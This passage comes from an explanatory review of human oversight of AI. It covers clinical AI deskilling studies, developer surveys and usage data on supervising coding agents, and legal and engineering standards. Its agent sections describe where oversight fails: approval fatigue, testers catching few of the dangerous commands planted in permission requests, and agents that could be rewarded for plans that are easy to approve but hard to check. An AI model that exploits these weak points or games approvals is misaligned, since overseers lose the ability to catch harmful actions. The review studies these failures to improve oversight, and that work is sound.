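The AI's alerts were much more productive, although the other radiologist might have caught some of those 204 cancers anyway. Radiologists also rejected more than half of the alerts, and only longer follow-up can show how often they were right to. When they overruled a "normal" tag, they found one cancer for every 95 women they recalled. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, the AI group would have had 15% fewer recalls than standard reading and still found 16.7% more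 cancers. Having radiologists read those examinations therefore added very little to detection. A screening programme would have to decide whether finding 20 cancers justifies reading about 155,000 examinations.

### Unaided skill after working with AI

Most of these results don't show what people can still do without the AI. Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they seldom use, and this may be happening in colonoscopy, where AI draws a box around suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. Across 20 randomised trials, such systems raised the adenoma detection rate by an average of 8 percentage points. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

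Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect polyps in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

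This is worrying, but the AI may not be the cause. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the AI, so the effect of anything else that changed that winter would look the same. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier. The patients also differed between the two periods, and although Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, which suggests that any additional growths missed were mostly less dangerous ones.

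A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find a loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The figures are the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
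|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain with the AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for the mix of patients, neither group had clearly changed by the end. The inexperienced doctors were also getting ordinary practice over those months, which could have hidden a loss.

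Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, so they may have become less careful but could recover once it was gone for good. The Norwegian measure also leaves out small polyps, where a loss of attention might appear first. The experienced Norwegian doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they had little reason to rely on it.

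Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. This is evidence against an inevitable decline in unaided skill, though gains from three more years of practice could again have hidden one. Doctors who learn with AI may even benefit. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies. The study compared only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the training from personal differences.

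Deskilling in colonoscopy is a plausible risk, supported so far by one worrying result. If it is real, it would harm patients whose doctor normally uses the AI but has to work without it, for example during a software failure.

### Product development at Procter & Gamble

The outcomes of office work are rarely as clear as whether a patient has cancer. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In the 2025 working paper, 776 employees developed ideas for real product problems during one-day workshops. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in a pair of one commercial and one research specialist, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Evaluators then rated the ideas. The table shows the average gain in quality over one person working without AI, in standard deviations.

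| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with it both proposed a mixture, so the AI seems to have supplied some of what a colleague from another department would have. Adding a second person to someone working with AI improved the average result by almost nothing, although pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas rated among the very best. That may matter more than the average to a company that needs one excellent product.

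The experiment involved real employees working on real problems, but the outcome was a rating of a proposal after a day's work, before anyone knew whether the products would sell. Like MASAI, it had no AI-only group, so it can't test for complementarity.

### What each kind of study can show

Researchers used two designs to study versions of the same tool in the Kenyan clinics. The trial randomly assigned which officers had the AI, so researchers could estimate its effect on patients, but they could learn little from about 100 failures in each group about which advice had helped or hurt. In the record review, physicians could trace a single recommendation from the AI's screen into the notes, but they couldn't tell what the officer would have written without it. Officers may also have clicked the button mostly for difficult cases.

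Before-and-after studies suit questions about skill, which changes over months of AI use, but many other things change over the same months. A hospital group could largely solve this problem by giving its doctors an AI in random order, then comparing the unaided performance of those who already have it with that of those still waiting.

Randomised trials are also slow compared with AI development. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its main result in 2026. The manufacturer updated the AI models three times during the German study, which lasted less than two years. A trial can still show that a way of dividing the work is safe with a particular system, but someone has to check that it is still safe after each update.

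The Polish centres could do that easily because their equipment switched the AI on or off by date. A hospital that kept a few randomly chosen AI-free days each month could keep measuring how much the current version helps and how well its doctors work without it. Patients seen on those days would lose whatever benefit the AI brings, so the hospital would have to limit the number of AI-free days and avoid them altogether where a missed case could be fatal.

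## Usage records and surveys of people supervising AI agents

In the clinics and screening programmes of the last section, the AI commented on one case at a time. An AI agent instead works towards a goal, such as fixing a fault in a program, through many steps that it chooses itself. The person's job therefore changes from judging single answers to supervisory control. Most of the evidence on how people do this job comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

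### How the supervisor's job changes

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and asked them to draw how they supervise. The researchers started from Thomas Sheridan's classic account of supervising automation such as autopilots, in which the supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. The developers also spent time waiting, reviewing finished work, fixing some of it by hand and updating the standing instructions that their agents reuse. A coding agent chooses how to reach the goal, so its supervisor often has to find out afterwards what it did.

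Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest stretches grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic also estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

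One person may supervise several agents at once. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four and checks in when needed. The agent may also have more expertise than its supervisor. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) reports that people with doctorates answer about 65% of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of advanced science, while the leading model of 2026 scores about 94%. A supervisor who can't judge such a model's reasoning has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a program passes its tests.

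### Approvals and interruptions

By default, Claude Code used to ask permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's February study, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions switched these requests off entirely in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

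Users who received permission requests approved 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, but careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they evidently do read when they have a real decision to make.

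Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) at Stanford independently collected similar records. *SWE-chat* covers almost 18,000 sessions over eight months to September 2026, from open-source developers who had agreed to have their work with various coding agents logged. Users interrupted in only 4.5% of turns but pushed back in another 45.7%, usually by correcting the agent or reporting that something didn't work. People in this sample therefore did most of their supervising after the agent had stopped. That works well when the agent has written a bad function, because they can ask it to rewrite the function, but it is too late to prevent the agent from deleting a database.

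Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 developers between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible use of limited attention if the request makes the danger obvious.

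Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They asked about seven types of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands, and 64% of developers often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so careful code review was a poor predictor of careful action review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents. Warning people about risks may therefore not be enough to make them review actions closely.

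These are self-reports, and it can be reasonable to approve a familiar, low-risk action without reading it closely. To find out what people miss, researchers have to show them a request they should refuse.

### What approval requests catch

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. It also ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that blocks actions it judges risky. The counts below are calculated from the published totals.

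| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89%. Blocking every command that either one flagged would have caught 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5%, which is lower than their overall rate and suggests that the two tended to miss the same commands.

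Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because those who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. Developers might be more careful with their own projects, though they would also be busier. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agent runs longer without stopping. A fuller comparison would also report how many harmless commands the automated check blocked.

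People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of those seven. It probably helped that the requests described each action in plain language and that unwanted actions were common. Some of the seven were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of people allowed.

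Yan also let some participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were later asked about. Setting rules in advance saves attention only if people are willing to choose "always" or "never".

### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

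A supervisor who misses a bad step may still catch the damage in the finished code, but programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed only 39% of the hidden defects, and those tasks were small. Real reviews often involve far more code, and 69% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

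*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, reports that some cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Tests are a good check unless the agent wrote both the tests and the code from the same misunderstanding.

Another agent can also do the reviewing. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on bugs from real software projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code went in, and the other half were found later. The best agent's top five findings covered 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. Together, the people and the agent would have caught 82.1%. The human score of 50% doesn't measure how many bugs reviewers normally find, because it results from how the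 researchers chose the bugs. The 64.2% is more informative, because it shows that an agent can find many of the bugs that people miss. Someone still has to read the agent's findings and discard the false ones.

### The case that oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents undermine the human oversight they depend on. Their argument has five steps:

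1. Agents can make costly mistakes that no one can fully anticipate in testing, so people have to supervise them while they work.
2. Good supervision takes attention, knowledge of the task and a current picture of what the agent is doing.
3. Long use of agents weakens all three, because people do less of the work themselves and approve a stream of mostly routine requests.
4. Current agents show users large amounts of fast-moving detail but give them little help in judging it.
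5. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, they may reward plans that are easy to approve over plans that are easy to check.

For the third step, Mitchell and colleagues cite automation research going back to Bainbridge, interviews with developers who felt distant from the code they had to review, and users' accounts of struggling to stay engaged. They also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity.

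There is good evidence that attention lapses, and Anthropic's experiment adds to it. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is much weaker, because essay writing differs from supervising an agent, brain connectivity is not a measure of skill, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results. A study that tested programmers' unaided ability before and after months of working with agents would be far more informative. The fifth step is a plausible warning, which Mitchell and colleagues present as a potential feedback loop.

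They propose remedies for both the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them.

| Changes to the interface | Changes to the organisation |
|---|---|
| Have supervisors record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation | Have staff regularly do the task without AI |
| At high-stakes moments, ask what assumption the approval rests on | Enforce breaks, rotate staff and split long tasks into shifts |
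| Require explicit verification before a consequential step | Keep the supervisor's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from approval |
| Group related actions so that people can review them together | Drop output targets that discourage careful checking |
| Automate checks that need no judgement | Plant known errors and see whether supervisors catch them |

Mitchell and colleagues don't test these remedies, and acknowledge that users may dislike the extra friction and that measuring supervisors' attention is a form of workplace surveillance. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This difference shows that supervising agents is harder, but people may still be able to learn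 to do it differently.

### The case for supervising by exception

Anthropic argues from the February data that experienced users have already stopped approving each action and instead watch for trouble. It concludes that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and proposes that agents review each other's code, with people stepping in only when an agent flags uncertainty or a change exceeds a set risk threshold.

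The experiment with dangerous commands strongly supports one part of this argument, that step-by-step approval protects people poorly. There is less evidence for the other part, that people step in when it matters. A rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns doesn't show that people interrupt at the right moments, and experienced users may simply give agents harder tasks. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers gave the agent's misunderstanding of the task as a reason for intervening, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Supervision by exception seems to keep the work on course, but other safeguards are needed to stop dangerous actions.

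In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, but still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Mitchell and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they too want limits set in advance, automated checks, and human attention saved for decisions that need judgement. The remaining disagreement is whether someone who rarely intervenes will still be able to when needed. Records of how often people intervened can't settle this, because they don't show how often intervention was needed.

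### One supervisor and four agents

Approving every step becomes unworkable as requests increase. If a person supervises N agents, each agent makes r requests an hour and each check takes t seconds, the person spends N × r × t seconds an hour on checks. If a share h of requests is harmful and the person catches a share c of those, N × r × h × (1 − c) harmful actions get through each hour.

Suppose four agents each make 25 requests an hour, and one request in 100 is harmful. Together they make 800 requests in an eight-hour day, of which eight are harmful. Suppose also that a quick check takes 8 seconds, roughly the average in Yan's experiment. The first four catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment.

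| Arrangement | Checking time per hour | Harmful requests caught | Harmful actions let through per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person quickly checks every request | 13 minutes | 13.6% | 6.9 |
| The same, at the rate found after 50 requests | 13 minutes | 5% | 7.6 |
| Automated check only | none | 89% | 0.9 |
| Automated check, then a quick human check of what it allows | up to 13 minutes | 89.6% | 0.8 |
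| Automated check, then two minutes on each of the five riskiest requests an hour | 10 minutes | 93% | 0.5 |

The supervisor reaches 50 requests in the first half-hour, so the second row describes most of the day. Spending a minute on each of the 100 requests that arrive every hour would take 100 minutes. At that pace, one person could supervise at most two agents, with ten minutes an hour left for other work. A hundred requests an hour is also well above the rate of alarms that the British guide for control rooms calls excessive.

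The last row also assumes that the five riskiest requests include half of the harmful ones the automated check missed, and that two minutes per request is long enough for the person to catch 80% of those. If the harmful requests look routine and so never reach the top five, the person will catch none of them in the ten minutes. Supervision by exception therefore depends heavily on how well the requests for human review are selected.

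The rate of one harmful request in 100 is only illustrative and probably too high for most work. At one in 10,000, the supervisor would see a harmful request about once every two and a half working weeks, and people usually miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

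## Design frameworks, standards and legal duties

Few organisations can run their own experiments before they put someone in charge of an AI, so most follow rules written by committees, standards bodies and legislators. These rules record what experts agree on, and while some are based on careful measurement, others have very little evidence behind them.

### What the National Academies recommended

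The National Academies committee doubts the common assumption that a person and an AI together will do better than either alone. In its view, they will do so only if people can understand and predict the AI's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. The committee also warns that an AI's accuracy influences people's decisions, so nobody should treat people as independent judges of its advice.

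The National Academies committee has most evidence on situation awareness, which it divides into three levels. An operator might see that the liquid in a tank is rising (level one), realise that the outlet is blocked (level two), and expect an overflow in ten minutes (level three). The committee's report cites a 2021 meta-analysis that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. This doesn't prove that raising awareness would improve performance, since skilled people may be better at both. The committee calls for research on how to improve people's awareness of what an AI is doing.

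The committee hopes that training methods for all-human teams will carry over to human-AI teams, but it wants research on what to teach, when and how. It insists that training can never make up for poor design and testing. It also says that researchers use so many different scales for trust and for people's understanding of an AI that their results are hard to compare, and it wants practical measures of how a team copes when the AI faces situations it can't handle. The report sets 57 research objectives, some of them 10 to 15 years away, which suggests that much of its advice in 2022 rested on judgement.

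### Whether "team" is the right model

The National Academies committee's dispute with Shneiderman over the word "team" is about interdependence. A soldier relies on a helmet and a map, but the committee doesn't count these as team members because they have no interdependent role in the task. It does count the dogs and drones that helped search a collapsed apartment building in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, and it doesn't require a drone to search the way a person would.

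Shneiderman worries that the word raises false hopes, and the National Academies report partly supports his concern. Its committee accepts that current AI falls well short of what a good teammate needs and that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear". The report also cites a 2018 experiment by McNeese and colleagues in which an AI communicated less proactively than human teammates did. Over time the people became less proactive too, and the team's coordination suffered.

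Experiments suggest that calling a machine a teammate affects people's behaviour more than their results. In *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon found that people who were told they were on a team with a computer conformed more to its suggestions than people who worked with the same computer without that label. Conforming helps only when the suggestions are good. Walliser and colleagues (2019), in *Team Structure and Team Building Improve Human–Machine Teaming With Autonomous Agents*, found that presenting a partner as a teammate instead of a tool improved people's attitudes and teamwork but not their performance. Performance improved in a second experiment, in which people set goals and clarified roles with their partner before starting. A designer can therefore leave open whether to call the machine a teammate and concentrate on the committee's practical questions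 about what each member has to know, do and pass on.

### Reasoning, memory and attention

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, propose a framework based on research into collective intelligence, a group's ability to perform well together. They divide a team's thinking into three functions, add the coordination between them, and give five design principles.

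| Function | AI's part | People's part | Design principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | checks consistency and flags conflicts between goals | make value judgements and take responsibility | define goals and constraints |
| Memory | retrieves past decisions and tracks who knows what | check the records and add know-how that nobody wrote down | build shared, traceable records |
| Attention | scans data constantly and flags anomalies | question the AI's output and handle unfamiliar cases | agree who watches what and when to escalate |
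| Coordination | keeps procedures running and logs them | decide who has authority and reorganise when necessary | divide the roles; train and evaluate the team |

The framework is useful as a checklist because a team can be strong in one function and weak in another. For example, if night nurses discover that an AI gives wrong results for patients with pacemakers but have nowhere to record it, the day shift will have to discover the problem again, however well both shifts reason.

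Its evidence comes mainly from groups of people. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) pooled data on 1,356 groups from 22 studies and found strong support for a three-factor model. This result can't show whether the same functions determine how well people work with an AI. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence on complementarity comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and prototypes.

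One of their firmest claims is poorly supported. They write that clinical teams outperform either clinicians or AI alone when the clinicians have learned to question the AI and the AI supplies evidence. Judging by its title, the study they cite is an experiment on how patients evaluate medical consultations. None of the three GPT-4 trials described earlier found that physicians using the model outscored the model alone.

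Gonzalez and colleagues also want the human and the AI each to do what they do best, which raises the dispute over the Fitts list again. Their call for continuous evaluation partly answers Dekker and Woods's objection, if evaluators test the whole team.

### Human-systems integration

Human-systems integration is an engineering process for designing a system around the people who will use it, from the first concept through years of operation. Its aim is to get the best performance from the whole system at the lowest total cost of ownership. As the National Academies report describes it, the work on an AI system would run roughly as follows:

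1. Engineers observe and interview the people who do the job, to learn how they share the work and what can go wrong.
2. They write requirements that cover what people need to know and decide, as well as what the software must do.
3. They build in stages and keep going back to users.
4. They test people and AI together, including on cases beyond the AI's competence.
5. After release, they log unexpected behaviour, check whether conditions have drifted away from the training data, and repeat user tests before each update.

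The committee cites an AI that detects diabetic eye disease as an example of neglecting the first step. The AI was about as accurate as specialists in controlled tests, but the committee reports that it proved unusable in Thai clinics. The system rejected about a fifth of the nurses' photographs as too poor to grade, often because the rooms weren't dark enough.

An American standard, HFES/ANSI 400, rates a system's readiness for human use on a scale from 1 to 9. A buyer can use it to spot software that works but has had little testing with users. Companies seldom build the same system both with and without this process, so the evidence for it comes mostly from case histories like the Thai one.

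The fifth step is the hardest to keep up. A company that updates its AI every month would need a standing group of users and a fixed set of test cases, and many companies that buy AI have neither.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and imposes special duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on human oversight. A provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must enable the people who oversee it to:

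- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decline to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The article doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved its start to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The same regulation softened a duty on AI literacy, which companies must now support among their staff without having to guarantee any particular level.

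*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. It also points to problems in enforcing a duty to make people aware of the bias. The earlier results for AI-trained physicians and security-aware developers suggest that this awareness may not help much.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border work. In the earlier face-matching experiment, people missed roughly half of the false matches when mismatches were rare. With two such checkers, about a quarter of false matches would get past both if their errors were independent, but the second checker would catch no more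 than the first if the same faces fooled them both.

### A standard for working beside robots

Rules about physical contact with machines have firmer support. ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 revision absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. One permitted method is for the robot to stop before anyone can reach it. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

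K(T₁ + T₂) + vT₁ + B + margin,

where K is the person's assumed walking speed (1.6 metres a second), T₁ the time the system takes to react, T₂ the time the robot takes to stop, v the robot's speed and B its braking distance. For a robot moving at 1 metre a second that reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in a further 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres, with a margin of 0.2 metres, the distance is 1.3 metres.

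Another method is to limit the force of any contact. The limits cover 29 areas of the body and draw on a study that measured the pressure at which 100 volunteers began to feel pain. Engineers can check a robot against these limits with a force gauge, but they have no instrument for checking whether a supervisor is still aware of automation bias. The revised standard also refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because even a low-force arm is dangerous if it is holding a knife.

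The 2026 regulation moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements. The Commission must write equivalent rules into the EU's separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, notes that the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet, although its essential safety requirements still apply in full.

### Deciding what an alarm-ranking AI should do

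A chemical plant might want an AI to rank its alarms so that operators see the urgent ones first when many go off at once. Article 14 might not cover this AI, because the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page mentions digital infrastructure, road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical production. The AI could still count as high-risk under the rules in the Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* if it is a safety component of a regulated product. A supplier might avoid that classification by describing the AI as mere user assistance, unless its failure would endanger people. The plant has good reason to design for oversight whether or not the law requires it.

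Decision scientists would first measure where the operators and the AI make mistakes. They could replay 200 past upsets, have both choose the alarm that needed action first, and compare the choices with what engineers later established. The results here are invented.

| | Upsets | Operators right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 150 | 100 | 138 |
| Maintenance or start-up | 50 | 38 | 27 |
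| All | 200 | 138 | 165 |

The AI is better overall, but the operators do better during maintenance because they know which sensors their colleagues have disconnected. If the plant uses the AI's ranking in normal running and the operators' judgement during maintenance, it gets 176 upsets right, 11 more than the AI alone. The plant knows in advance when maintenance will happen, so nobody has to recognise during an emergency that the AI is wrong.

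All 11 come from only 50 upsets, so the plant should confirm the result on new ones. It should also weight the errors by severity, because missing a runaway reaction is far worse than missing a stopped pump. Giving the AI the maintenance log might remove the operators' advantage, and the plant would then have to measure again.

### Designing what the operator sees

Psychologists would next consider whether operators should commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is impractical in a flood of alarms like the one at Milford Haven, so the AI's ranking of the alarms has to appear at once. Its suggested cause can sometimes wait until the operator has noted their own. If a vessel will overflow in ten minutes and the response takes four, the operator can spare 30 seconds to think first. If the vessel will overflow in five minutes, the suggestion should appear immediately.

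Each top-ranked alarm should appear beside evidence that the operator can check, such as the flow into and out of the vessel. A second screen should list all alarms in chronological order, so that a low ranking never hides one. A warning about disconnected sensors should appear only when maintenance begins, because operators would soon stop noticing a permanent one.

After each upset, operators should learn from a short review whether the AI's ranking was right. Because most reviews will confirm that it was, operators may come to demand more evidence before they challenge it. Simulator sessions with frequent AI errors could counteract this, but introducing errors in the live plant would be dangerous.

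### Preparing for failure

Engineers would assume that both the AI and the operators will sometimes fail. Suppose there are 40 serious upsets a year in normal operation. With an 8% error rate, the AI misranks about three of them. If operators catch half of those, the automatic shutdown system has to stop between one and two upsets a year. If that system fails once in 100 attempts, an upset gets past the AI, the operators and the shutdown system about once in 60 years.

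This figure assumes that the failures are independent, but a single faulty level sensor could mislead the AI, reassure the operator and disable the shutdown. The shutdown therefore needs its own sensors and must not rely on the AI's output. If the AI stops working, the screen should return to the ordinary alarm list with its fixed priorities. Gonzalez and colleagues also recommend this kind of fallback to human-only operation.

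In a hazard analysis with STPA, the engineers would also ask questions such as what happens if an alarm drops down the ranking while an operator is still dealing with it. For the joint tests, they could borrow from Joint Activity Testing and give crews rankings that range from excellent to badly misleading. They should also make the AI fail partway through an upset, which the nuclear simulator study did not do with its automation.

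### Where the disciplines disagree

A decision scientist would normally show all the advice at once, since a rational person can ignore whatever doesn't help. Psychologists have evidence that early advice can mislead people and that late advice has little effect. An engineer would ask how many minutes remain before the vessel overflows. The plant can find out which order works better for its own operators by testing both in a simulator.

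The disciplines also disagree about trust. Gonzalez and colleagues want calibrated trust, but they also cite findings that link trust to better team performance and recommend training that builds it. Decision scientists care only whether people follow the AI in the right cases. In Rieger and colleagues' experiments, trust hardly differed between the groups, so trust ratings alone would not have revealed the improvement. Engineers would prefer a plant that stays safe even when operators trust the AI too much.

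Practice without the AI is another point of conflict. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should be involved at all if always following the AI works better. Bainbridge would answer that someone has to be in practice to take over when the AI fails. If the plant switched the AI off for a tenth of normal running, operators would face about four of the 40 upsets without it and misrank about one more a year. Simulator practice avoids that extra error but lacks the surprise of a real fault.

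### Requirements with little experimental support

Several of these requirements are sensible but have little direct testing behind them.

| Requirement | Source | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias | Article 14 | Warnings about a specific weakness have helped; general awareness has little support. |
| A stop button | Article 14 | It works only if someone notices the danger in time, which the Tempe operator did not. |
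| Confirmation by two people | Article 14 | The benefit depends on how independent their errors are, which the law does not require anyone to measure. |
| Awareness shared between people and AI | National Academies | It predicts performance in human teams; the committee calls for research on teams with AI. |
| Joint reviews after each incident | Gonzalez and colleagues | A 2013 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefs improve performance by about 20–25%, but it studied people without AI. |

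Weak evidence matters more for some of these rules than for others. A stop button costs little and could prevent a disaster, so a regulator can reasonably require one without waiting for a trial. Having two people confirm every match, however, doubles the labour, and a regulator could fairly easily add known mismatches to the checks to see whether the second person catches any.
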